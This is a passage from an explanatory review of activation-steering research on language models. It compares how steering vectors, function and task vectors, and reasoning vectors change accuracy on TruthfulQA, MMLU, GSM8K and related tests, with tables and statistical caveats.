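The network's layers retrieve stored facts in response to the question, while steering adds the same vector for every question. That vector can change how later layers use the retrieved facts. For example, it might weaken a tendency to favor popular beliefs, if that tendency keeps the model from giving the right answer on many questions.

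If we add a direction found by a truth probe before the model has chosen an answer, the later layers could also represent any answer as more true, without the right one becoming more likely. Cheng and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem by also using the probe to check what the model has written.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured the facts that models store but don't state, which are the facts steering might release. It tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The roughly 1,700 questions covered four relations that are hard to guess, such as who someone's spouse is or which company makes a product. For each question, the team collected 1,000 random samples and the answer the model gave when it chose the most likely token at each step. A language model graded these answers against the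 correct one, which the team added to the pool if it was missing.

Gekhman and colleagues pair right answers with wrong ones and measure knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score. They call three of the scores external because they need only the model's output probabilities. Two of these use the probability that the model would write the answer, and the third is the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is true. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the model's activations, trained on other questions.

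One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. There are two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Answer probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, asking the model ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

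The probe beat every external score for all three models and all four relations, by an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge varies a lot between models. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it.

Liu and colleagues' objection to earlier probing work also applies here, because the probe had training that the external scores did not. Gekhman and colleagues reduce the problem by ranking competing answers to the same question. For a probe that only detects uncertainty, this would be harder than labelling separate statements.

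They also tested what this knowledge is worth in practice:

| How the answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's usual answer | 21.2% |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| Probe's favourite among 1,000 samples | 23.7% |
| Probe's favourite, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |

Choosing answers with the probe gained 2.5 points. Another 8.3 points were out of reach because the model never wrote the correct answer. Steering that made the model write those answers could in principle gain these points too, but Gekhman and colleagues did not test steering. The reason the model fails to write the correct answer may also differ from question to question, as the Volvo bus example suggests, in which case a fixed vector would help little.

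### What happens on MMLU and TriviaQA

Wang and colleagues used SADI to target knowledge scores directly. They built its edits for MMLU from exam questions with right and wrong answers, and for TriviaQA from questions followed by either the right answer or a blank. Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 44.9% to 48.2% on MMLU and from 41.6% to 44.0% on TriviaQA, where it had to write the answer. On TriviaQA, a version of SADI with randomly chosen heads scored 42.9%, achieving more than half of the gain. Adding a fixed vector in the selected heads gave 41.5%, no better than the unsteered model.

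Cheng and colleagues used steering to raise the same model's MMLU score by 2.2 points, from 60.2% to 62.4%. Their unsteered score is 15 points above the one Wang and colleagues got for that model, so test setup can affect the score several times more than steering does. Their method gained far more on tests of everyday reasoning, which require little specialised knowledge. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 93.5%.

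Truthfulness vectors have a mixed record on other tests. Cheng and colleagues applied the vectors and probes they had built on TruthfulQA to multiple-choice versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Scores rose from 49.5% to 59.3% on Natural Questions and from 61.2% to 67.6% on TriviaQA. These gains are larger than those Li and colleagues found with ITI on LLaMA-7B, but they are still gains in choosing an answer rather than recalling it. REAL reports improvements on MQuAKE, which requires combining facts, and CLUTRR, which involves family relationships, using heads selected on TruthfulQA.

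Skifstad and colleagues measured MMLU under the same steering that raised truthfulness, without tuning any settings for it:

| Model | Truthful × informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48.6% → 67.8% | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.2% → 63.6% | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.2% → 76.3% | 78.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.3% → 84.7% | 82.8% → 75.4% |

Both Qwen models lost more than seven points on MMLU, well beyond the variation between runs. The loss can be avoided, since ODESteer, another method in the same comparison, brought the 14B model to 71.6% on truthfulness with MMLU almost unchanged. Adding a plain activation difference lowered MMLU the most, by 16 to 19 points on each of the three models where the team tried it.

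Every one of these MMLU runs used five worked examples, so they also directly test whether steering adds anything to a few-shot prompt. ITI raised the score on all four models, by 2.0 and 2.5 points on the two smaller ones and by 0.2 on the two larger. But the team measured Gemma's unsteered score twice, in separate experiments, and got 51.9% and 54.5%. That 2.6-point difference is larger than any of ITI's gains. The MMLU gains also did not track truthfulness, since ITI lowered the truthfulness score on two of the four models.

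Wang and colleagues ran MMLU and TriviaQA only without examples in the prompt, so the gains from steering there can't be compared with those from few-shot prompting. On TruthfulQA, steering alone raised MC1 from 27.7% to 32.2%, five examples alone raised it to 33.4%, and the two together raised it to 36.0%. On a sentiment test with five possible ratings, steering added 7 points and examples added 25.

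Steering beat in-context examples on one kind of knowledge test. In NQSwap, a passage in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, and one score measures how often the model gives its remembered answer. Llama-3-8B did so 26.6% of the time without steering and 43.7% with in-context examples instead. REAL, which steers with vectors built from SAE features, reached 49.3%. The last two figures each have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. In this test, the model has already learned the fact, and every question presents the same obstacle, the model's tendency to trust the passage. On a similar test, MacNoise, REAL led in-context examples by three points, less than the standard deviation of the in-context examples' score.

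## Can one vector replace the examples in a prompt?

The comparisons so far have compared steering with worked examples in the prompt. In 2023, two teams built steering vectors from the examples themselves. Given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, happy →", a language model will usually write "sad". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model picks up the task from the prompt with no change to its weights. The prompt "happy →" alone does not specify the task. Both teams took a vector from the model's activations on the first kind of prompt, inserted it while the model processed the second, and often got opposites again. On simple tasks with one-word answers, a single vector can provide most of the benefit of the examples. But a vector that only matches the examples does not raise a model's best score, because anyone can include examples in a prompt.

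### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts with a rough test on GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model. The team ran GPT-J on many prompts showing pairs of opposites and averaged its activations at the last token before its answer. When they added this average at layer 12 while GPT-J processed prompts containing only a new word, it produced the right opposite 24.3% of the time.

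The average activation contains everything the model computes at that point, much of it unrelated to opposites. To isolate the useful part, the team searched among the attention heads, since only these move information from the example tokens to the last token.

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples of a task, and record each head's average output at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers within the examples, so that "hot" might go with "down" and "up" with "cold". The model can no longer work out the task, and the right answer becomes less probable.
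3. Run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The rise in the probability of the right answer is that head's effect. If "sad" goes from 0.02 to 0.05, for instance, the effect is 0.03.
4. Repeat this for every head, average the effects over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of the heads that remain. The sum is the function vector.

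Todd and colleagues built the vector from the average outputs of 10 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, and using more heads made little difference on most tasks. They used the same ten heads for every task, so only the average outputs differed. They added the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the network. On the opposites task, this raised GPT-J's accuracy to 48.2%, twice what the average activation had achieved.

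The next table gives average accuracy on six tasks: finding opposites, capitalising a word, naming a country's capital, translating a word into French, forming past tenses, and forming plurals.

| Model | Parameters | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Accuracy varied widely between tasks. With a function vector, GPT-J got 83.2% of capitals right but only 19.7% of past tenses. On 34 other tasks, it averaged 46.1% and Llama 2 averaged 74.2%. The vector barely raised GPT-J's accuracy on a few tasks, including finding synonyms and judging whether a film review is positive.

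The vector also worked in ordinary sentences unlike the prompts it came from. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning "The word 'x', means", with a real word in place of x, it gave that word's opposite 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted a task vector without searching for heads. They gave the model a few examples followed by a dummy word, such as "plum", and an arrow, and copied one layer's activation at that final arrow as the task vector. They then ran the model on "happy →" alone and replaced the arrow's activation at the same layer with the task vector. Because the vector comes from the "plum" prompt, it cannot contain the answer for "happy". They chose the layer by testing candidates on separate words, and the best layer was at a similar intermediate depth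 in all their models.

They tried 18 tasks on seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. Without examples the models scored 10% to 20% on average. The task vector brought them to about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they reached with examples in the prompt. These are the results for opposites in four of the models:

| Model | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 37% | 68% | 76% |
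| LLaMA-7B | 33% | 74% | 70% |
| LLaMA-13B | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| LLaMA-30B | 37% | 76% | 82% |

The vector beat the examples only in LLaMA-7B. That lead is probably about two words, because nearly all the team's scores with a vector or with examples are multiples of two points, as they would be with 50 test words. Larger differences occurred on other tasks, in both directions. Pythia-12B named the next letter of the alphabet 96% of the time with the vector and 76% with examples, but Pythia-2.8B translated 26% of English words into Spanish with the vector and 76% with examples.

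### What the vector contributes

Todd and colleagues use opposites to show that the vector cannot work as a fixed step from "happy" to "sad". If adding v to the vector for "happy" gave "sad", then adding v to "sad" would have to give "happy", since each is the opposite of the other. Adding v twice would lead back to the start, so 2v = 0 and v would have to be zero. Later layers must therefore look up the opposite in response to the vector. This fits their finding that adding the vector near the end of the network has almost no effect.

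Hendel and colleagues found that the vector can override the examples in a prompt. They gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector of another. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model wrote the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

Models also seem to rely on these function-vector heads when they learn from examples in the usual way. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled heads in 12 models of up to seven billion parameters by fixing their outputs at an average value. They used one set of tasks to find the function-vector heads and another to test the effect of disabling them. Disabling these heads lowered few-shot accuracy much more than disabling random heads did. They also tested a rival explanation, induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of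 the current token and copy what came next. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads.

Function vectors are therefore a clear case of elicitation. The vector for opposites is the same for every word, so GPT-J must already have encoded the answers. The vector supplied the missing indication that the task was to give opposites.

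### Few-shot accuracy as the ceiling

The jump from 5.5% to 57.5% is hard to compare with the gains on TruthfulQA or MMLU because it starts from a prompt that leaves out the task. Todd and colleagues scored their vectors only on questions that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so the few-shot score on those questions is 100% by construction. GPT-J's 57.5% means that the vector reproduced a little over half of those correct answers. Including the questions that the model got wrong hardly changed the results.

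The vector can shorten the prompt and reduce the computation needed to run the model. It raises accuracy about as much as two examples do, judging by the tests in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). On five groups of tasks, Llama-13B averaged 10.3% with neither examples nor vector, 72.3% with a task vector built from ten examples, and 72.9% with two examples in the prompt and no vector. Adding the vector to a prompt with four examples raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. But the vector came from prompts with ten examples each, so the fair comparison is with a longer prompt that includes those examples too.

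Vectors beat examples in a few of Todd and colleagues' experiments. In one, GPT-J had to name the capital of the last country in a list. The team made a vector for this task by taking the vector for "name the capital of the first country", adding the one for "copy the last item" and subtracting the one for "copy the first item". This composed vector scored 60%, compared with 32% for ten examples in the prompt and 15% for an ordinary function vector. Composed vectors beat ten examples on three of eight such tasks. On finding the opposite of the last word in a list, however, the composed vector scored 7% and the examples 25%.

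The successes probably reflect a weakness of the examples. GPT-J could pick the last item and name capitals, but ten examples may not have made clear that it should do both. A written instruction might also have made this clear, though GPT-J is a base model and may not have followed one.

### Vectors from written instructions

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to instructions such as "Provide a word that is the semantic opposite". For each of about 50 tasks, a larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote many instructions, and the team kept the five that worked best. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so the uninformative prompts contained one of three substitutes of similar length: a nonsense string, a fragment of Wikipedia, or an instruction for a different task. The search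 for heads was otherwise the same.

Adding the resulting vectors to prompts with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Models with post-training benefited more than base models. Prompting again gave much higher accuracy. With one of the five best instructions in the prompt, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 83% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 85%. With ten examples they scored 79% and 85%. An instruction of a few words also requires no access to the model's activations.

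The team also found that an instruction and a set of examples mostly did not put the model into the same internal state. When they compared the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, the two sets had seven heads in common in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. Adding both vectors at once gave higher accuracy than either alone in three of the four main models, which would make sense if they carried different information. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so some of the benefit must come from stronger steering.

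Instruction vectors taken from a post-trained model can also work in its base model. They substantially raised the accuracy of three base models, nearly to the level that the same vectors reached in the post-trained models, but they had little effect on the Llama-3.2 base models or slightly lowered their accuracy. Results from a handful of models may overstate how well the method works, since *Steering off Course*, a later replication on many more models, found much less consistent effects.

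### What a single vector cannot express

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector acts like one example, made by blending the examples in the original prompt. They base their argument on a simplified transformer that learns from pairs of vectors, each with an input x and an output y. This network in effect estimates a matrix W that turns inputs into outputs, by adding up one term y xᵀ per example. Several examples can give W a higher rank, but a single example gives W = y xᵀ, which has rank one. For any input z, the output is then y multiplied by the number x·z, so all outputs lie along one line.

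This creates a problem for tasks that run in both directions. Suppose the task is to switch the case of a letter, so that "a" becomes "A" and "A" becomes "a". The matrix must satisfy Wx = y and Wy = x. If W has rank one, all its outputs lie on one line, so x = cy for some number c. Then Wy = cy, and Wx = W(cy) = c²y. Since Wx must equal y, c² = 1. A rank-one matrix can therefore handle a two-way task only if x = y, which is copying, or x = −y, which is sign reversal.

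Dong and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-7B with mixed prompts that contained examples in both directions:

| Two-way task | Ten examples in the prompt | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Switch between lower and upper case | 100% | 55% |
| Switch between present tense and "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Switch between singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| Translate between English and Spanish | 64% | 43% |
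| Copy a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Give the opposite of an adjective | 83% | 73% |

The case task is the clearest example. Task vectors scored 91% from lower to upper case and 99% from upper to lower, but on a mixture of the two the model could find the right letter but not the right case. Copying worked, as predicted, and so did opposites, which the team treats as the x = −y exception, as if "happy" and "sad" differed by a sign. Opposites, the favourite example in this literature, are thus an unusually easy two-way task.

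The theory describes real models only loosely. Taken literally, it implies that a task vector could not translate a whole vocabulary even in one direction, because the matrix's outputs all lie on one line. Yet Llama-7B translated from English to French correctly 84% of the time with a task vector. It makes more sense to read x and y as two kinds of word, such as lower-case and upper-case letters, and to assume that later layers choose the particular word. The experiments also cover only vectors copied from example prompts, so a vector trained by gradient descent to switch case might succeed.

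A vector may also fall short because the model stores the task in several places. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to infer a linear rule from numerical examples. Task vectors emerged without special training. Inserting one reduced the average squared error from about 1.2, the level of random guessing, to about 0.25, but the examples themselves still did better. In deeper networks, information about the task seemed to spread across layers, and no single activation captured it well.

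### From one-word answers to MMLU and GSM8K

Nearly all these tasks have one-word answers. Hendel and colleagues used only single-token answers, and Todd and colleagues checked only the first token of longer ones. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) likewise describes the research as focused on single-token answers and on tasks that are easy to infer from examples.

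Newer models show the same pattern and its limits. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) tested task vectors on Google's Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, vectors taken after more examples worked better, much as longer prompts do. The other two required counting the colours or fruits in a list of three words. On these, the vectors recovered less than half of the few-shot accuracy, even when taken from prompts with 32 examples. The Gemma models did learn to count from the examples, but one activation did not capture what they had learned. Alibaba's Qwen3 models had trouble with the same two tasks. For longer answers made up of several subtasks, a vector's influence faded from one part to the next.

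A list of three words is a much smaller problem than a GSM8K question, which requires the model to keep track of several quantities over many written steps. The large gains above come from telling the model which task to do, but the task is already clear from a GSM8K question or an MMLU question with its four options. A vector could still raise a base model's score by getting it to answer in the required form, as Sinii and colleagues' trained vectors probably did in part. Davidson and colleagues left out several classification tasks, including a multiple-choice test of common sense, because the instructions often did not specify the form of the answer.

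Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, tried the method on harder tests: GSM8K, an easy and a hard set of MATH problems, and MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU. They ran the model on solved problems with and without the written reasoning and took the difference between the two runs' activations at the answer tokens. They averaged these differences to get the vector, then added it while the model reasoned about new problems. The unsteered model was already instructed to think step by step. Across the four tests, the vector raised scores by an average of 2.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

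Even these gains depended on which layer received the vector. Steering the middle layers, where function vectors and task vectors work best, improved scores little or lowered them, while steering early and late layers worked better. Averaged over all layers, the steered models scored below the unsteered ones.

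## How much do fixed vectors add on maths and logic tests?

Researchers in this area use GSM8K more than any other test. Three studies from 2026 report that a fixed vector raised accuracy on it by 0.7 to 4 points, or 9 to 53 more right answers out of 1,319. Researchers derive the vector from a contrast, such as right solutions against wrong ones, and add the same vector for every question. Function vectors can help by indicating the task, but a maths problem already makes the task clear, so these vectors must change how the model works through the problem or how it presents the answer.

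### Right answers against wrong ones

The obvious way to build a steering vector is to contrast a model's own successes with its failures. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, tried this on three tasks. In the inductive task, the model finishes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to" with the right name. In the deductive task, taken from a set of puzzles called bAbI, the model reads that mice are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a mouse, and must work out what Gertrude fears. The third task is GSM8K.

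Examples of bad reasoning are harder to find than examples of good reasoning. Højer and colleagues first asked the model for wrong answers, but a model that gives a wrong answer on request may still be reasoning well. They settled on two alternatives, questions the model had got wrong and strings of 75 random characters. The random strings help separate working on a task from reading gibberish, but that is different from separating good reasoning from bad. The team added the first principal component of the activation differences at the middle layer, trying strengths from −1 to 1 on two small base models, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, and from −3 to 3 on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

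The Pythia models got slightly better at the naming task. The vector for Pythia-2.8B came from sentences where the right name appears first, yet it helped mostly on sentences where the right name appears second. The team suspects that the vector encodes position, so it may have pushed the model towards names in one position. The team didn't report bAbI or GSM8K results for the Pythia models, which were too weak at both.

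Mistral improved on both. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose and fell unevenly as the strength changed, and the examples in which steering corrected a wrong answer use a strength of −2.6. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a negative strength is not a problem in itself, but the direction of steering had to be chosen using the test scores. Højer and colleagues plot accuracy against strength without giving the scores as numbers, so their gains are hard to compare with later ones.

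The change in score is the number of answers steering corrects minus the number it spoils, and two of their sample solutions show one of each. One problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes two blue bolts and half as much white. Unsteered Mistral answered 2.5, while the steered model wrote that half of two is one and correctly answered 3. In the other problem, monthly downloads fall by 30% from 180. The unsteered model correctly got 126 for that month and 366 in total, but at strength 3 the model wrote 120 and ended with 360.

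### Three kinds of logic

Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built separate vectors for deduction, induction (inferring a rule from examples) and abduction (choosing the best explanation). For each kind they wrote a strong prompt and a weak one. The strong prompt for deduction lists forms of argument such as modus ponens, while the weak one just asks whether the statement is true. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly with the strong prompt but wrongly with the weak one, and averaged its activations over each answer. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones, and used its weights as the vector. A refined version also pulls the three vectors towards one another, while keeping each close to the SAE features most active in successful answers of its kind. They added the vectors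 at layer 13, at every generated token.

On 1,050 deduction problems with three possible answers, the refined vector raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 49.0% to 56.5%. Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model from OpenAI, each gained a little over two points. For induction, Wang and Lei measured how much the model's wording overlapped with a reference rule, not whether its answers were right. That score rose by one to three points.

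The abduction gain is smaller than it looks. Steering raised Llama's score from 32.3% to 41.0%, but the task is to pick the better of two explanations, so guessing would score 50%. An unsteered score that far below chance suggests a fault in how the model answered or in how its answers were scored. Wang and Lei also drop answers that end without a choice, so the steered and unsteered scores may not cover the same questions.

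Wang and Lei then tried the vectors on GSM8K, where unsteered Llama scored 76.3%. The refined vectors raised this to 79.4% (deduction), 78.3% (induction) and 78.6% (abduction). The three unrefined vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, yet each added 1.5 to 2.1 points. Similarly, Højer and colleagues found that a bAbI vector raised Mistral's GSM8K accuracy almost as much as GSM8K's own vector did. Both teams conclude that the vectors capture something useful about reasoning in general, but when unrelated directions give nearly the same gain, a shared side effect is at least as likely, such as more explicit steps or fewer unfinished answers. Wang and Lei found that the deduction vector favours words like "therefore" and "since". They did not report a random-vector control, which would help settle the matter.

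### Rewriting a model's own solutions

Ouyang, Lin and Kim (2026), in *DenseSteer*, noticed that larger Qwen2.5 models tend to solve GSM8K problems in fewer, fuller steps than small ones. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 50 of a small model's own solutions in that style, mostly by merging neighbouring steps. The difference in means between the rewritten and original solutions, taken at the last token, is the vector. (Whether fuller steps are what helps is a separate question about style.)

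Ouyang and colleagues tested steering on five sets of maths problems, about 2,560 in all. Qwen2.5-3B's overall score rose from 61.2% to 62.5%, a gain of about 32 problems. Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 52.5% to 52.7%, a gain of about four. They say steering does especially well on the AMC and AIME competitions. With steering, Qwen solved three of the 30 AIME problems, up from none, while Llama solved two, down from three. On AMC, Qwen's score did not change and Llama solved ten of the 40 problems, up from six.

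The controls were vectors built from rewrites that should not help. All of them beat the unsteered Qwen2.5-3B, which scored 83.8% on GSM8K in that run. Vectors from random paraphrases reached 84.6%, and vectors from compact but incorrect solutions reached 84.3%. The real vector reached 85.9%, a gain of 2.1 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for the controls. In the paper's main results, though, the same method scored 84.8% on the same model and test, barely above the best control. The two runs differ by about 14 questions, nearly as many as the 16 questions gained in the main results.

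The paper's largest gain was on LogiQA, a test of logical reading comprehension, where accuracy rose from 44.2% to 58.2%. These percentages fit a set of 450 questions, which would make the gain 63 answers, far too many for luck. But the best strength was −4, so the vector helped when the team steered the model away from the dense style. Ouyang and colleagues take the result as evidence that dense reasoning carries over to logic, which is hard to reconcile with the negative strength. On MMLU the score stayed at 64.6%.

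### A fixed vector against a typed instruction

Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *RISER*, argue that one vector cannot suit every question. They ran models on 500 MMLU questions with prompts that encourage careful reasoning and prompts that suppress it. They sorted the resulting differences in activations into six groups, such as numerical calculation and scientific analysis, and averaged each group to get a vector. A small network, the router, chooses which vectors to add for each question and how strongly. They trained the router with reinforcement learning on other exam questions.

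The study's baselines include a single fixed vector at its best-performing strength and a chain-of-thought prompt. The prompt beat the fixed vector in seven of eight comparisons on GSM8K and MATH, and the vector led by 0.3 points in the other, Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. The router did better than the fixed vector, beating the unsteered models by 3.0 to 6.5 points. Its margin over the better of two prompting methods (a single chain of thought or a vote among five) ranged from −0.1 to 1.4 points.

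Ye and colleagues also compared the router with LoRA fine-tuning on seven tests. On each test, LoRA's score equals, to the decimal, either the router's or that of the model with a chain-of-thought prompt, which makes the comparison hard to trust.

### The gains side by side

The table gives results for Wang and Lei's refined deduction vectors, the DenseSteer vectors, and the single fixed vector from Ye and colleagues. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. The last column shows the best non-steering method the study tried. Question counts for GSM8K assume the full test.

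| Contrast | Model | Test (questions) | Unsteered | Steered | Gain in points | Gain in questions | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right v. wrong deduction | Llama-3.1-8B | Deduction (1,050) | 49.0% | 56.5% | +7.5 | +79 | None |
| Right v. wrong deduction | Gemma-2-9B | Deduction (1,050) | 56.9% | 59.1% | +2.2 | +23 | None |
| Right v. wrong deduction | GPT-OSS-20B | Deduction (1,050) | 56.1% | 58.4% | +2.3 | +24 | None |
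| Right v. wrong deduction | Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K (1,319) | 76.3% | 79.4% | +3.1 | +41 | None |
| Dense v. original solutions | Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K (1,319) | 43.1% | 44.8% | +1.7 | +22 | Fine-tuning, 49.2% |
| Dense v. original solutions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K (1,319) | 63.1% | 65.1% | +2.0 | +26 | Fine-tuning, 72.3% |
| Dense v. original solutions | Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K (1,319) | 79.0% | 79.7% | +0.7 | +9 | Fine-tuning, 78.7% |
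| Dense v. original solutions | Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K (1,319) | 83.6% | 84.8% | +1.2 | +16 | Fine-tuning, 83.7% |
| Dense v. original solutions | Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 (500) | 18.4% | 15.6% | −2.8 | −14 | Fine-tuning, 33.4% |
| Dense v. original solutions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 (500) | 40.0% | 41.4% | +1.4 | +7 | Fine-tuning, 50.0% |
| Dense v. original solutions | Llama-3.2-3B | MATH500 (500) | 46.0% | 43.4% | −2.6 | −13 | Fine-tuning, 51.6% |
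| Dense v. original solutions | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 (500) | 63.0% | 64.6% | +1.6 | +8 | Fine-tuning, 61.6% |
| Careful v. careless reasoning | Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K (1,319) | 79.8% | 82.9% | +3.1 | +41 | Prompt, 85.3% |
| Careful v. careless reasoning | Llama-3-8B | GSM8K (1,319) | 84.5% | 88.5% | +4.0 | +53 | Prompt, 88.2% |
| Careful v. careless reasoning | Qwen2.5-14B | GSM8K (1,319) | 86.5% | 88.6% | +2.1 | +28 | Prompt, 90.5% |
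| Careful v. careless reasoning | Qwen2.5-32B | GSM8K (1,319) | 90.9% | 91.9% | +1.0 | +13 | Prompt with voting, 93.5% |

A score on a finite test is an estimate. For a model that gets about 80% of GSM8K right, the standard error is 1.1 points, or about 1.6 for the difference between two such scores. A common threshold for taking a gain seriously is twice its standard error, which is roughly 3 points on GSM8K and 6 on MATH500. Only three of the sixteen gains pass: Llama-3.1-8B's on deduction, Llama-3-8B's on GSM8K and, narrowly, Qwen2.5-7B's on GSM8K.

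That calculation is too strict because it treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. When a model answers the same questions with and without steering, the standard error of the gain, counted in questions, is roughly the square root of the number of answers that steering either fixed or broke. Qwen2.5-3B's published GSM8K scores give 16 extra correct answers, which is compatible with steering fixing 58 and breaking 42, or fixing 23 and breaking 7. In the first case, the standard error is 10 and the gain could easily be luck. In the second, it is 5.5 and the gain is probably real.

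All nine GSM8K scores rose, which would happen once in 512 times if each were equally likely to rise or fall. Choosing the steering strength that scores best tilts the odds slightly towards a rise, but a small real effect on GSM8K seems likely. It is less clear whether the effect carries over to harder problems. Ouyang and colleagues built their vectors from GSM8K solutions, and both Llama models lost more than two points on MATH500.

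### Do weak models gain more?

On GSM8K, the gain from Ye and colleagues' fixed vector shrank from 3.1 to 2.1 to 1.0 points as their Qwen models grew. Much of this decline is because the larger models had fewer errors to fix. The vector removed a fairly steady share of the three models' errors, at 15%, 16% and 11%. On MATH the gains instead grew with model size, from 0.3 to 0.8 to 1.1 points. Ouyang and colleagues say that steering their smallest models brought more limited and less uniform gains. A model can also be too weak for this method, as the Pythia models showed, since a contrast between successes and failures needs some successes.

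Wang and Lei's abduction results seem to show most clearly that weaker models gain more from steering. Llama started at 32.3% and gained 8.7 points, GPT-OSS started at 45.1% and gained 5.4, and Gemma started at 54.7% and gained 3.5. In these runs, the model always chose its most likely next token. When Wang and Lei instead averaged five randomly sampled answers, Llama's gain shrank to 3.1 points. Its steered score hardly changed (41.0% to 42.1%), but its unsteered score rose from 32.3% to 39.0%. Anything that lowers the unsteered score, including bad luck, makes the model look weaker and the gain look larger, so some of the link between weak models and large gains is an artefact of subtracting that score.

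There is a stronger case that poor prompting explains the gains. Several of these vectors are made from prompts and act as substitutes for an instruction, so a model that has already received the instruction should gain less from them. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest version, which subtracts the activations for a direct question from those for the same question with "Let's think step by step" added. He and Tang (2025), in *Learning to Ponder*, start from much the same contrast and train a small controller to decide how often to add the vector.

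Fixed vectors seem to add less when the model already has a chain-of-thought prompt. Ye and colleagues' vector added 1.0 to 4.0 points on GSM8K to models without such a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues gained 0.7 to 2.0 points over unsteered models that had one. The CoT vectors of Wu, Cai and colleagues, also added on top of a step-by-step instruction, gained an average of 1.1 points on one model and 2.4 on the other. This evidence is only suggestive because the studies used different models. A direct test would add the same vector to the same model with and without the prompt, and no study here does that.

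As on MMLU, the test set-up can change scores more than steering does. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 76.3% on GSM8K in Wang and Lei's experiment but 66.0% in Sinii and colleagues' experiment, which required the answer to be in a box. This ten-point gap is more than twice the largest GSM8K gain in the table.

A strong prompt usually raises scores more than steering does. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) found that difference-in-means vectors improved the maths scores of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, but a prompt with eight worked solutions scored well above the best steering method on every test. Syllogism tests, which measure whether a model can judge an argument's validity regardless of its subject matter, are an exception. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), chain-of-thought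 prompting scored 12% to 64% lower than steering, in relative terms, in every setting. However, that method steers with lightweight trained components, and fine-tuning did about as well on the Qwen and Gemma models.

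## Does changing the length or style of reasoning raise accuracy?

Researchers can also build a steering vector from how a model reasons, regardless of whether its answers are right. They contrast long solutions with short ones, or passages where the model checks its work with passages where it continues without checking. Much of this work uses thinking models, which are trained to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Steering changes how long models reason and how often they backtrack. Accuracy rises clearly when a model that can reason at length is running in a mode that skips it, and when an unsteered model would reach its length limit before giving an answer. When the limit leaves enough room to finish, accuracy mostly stays level or falls slightly.

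### Turning one behaviour up or down

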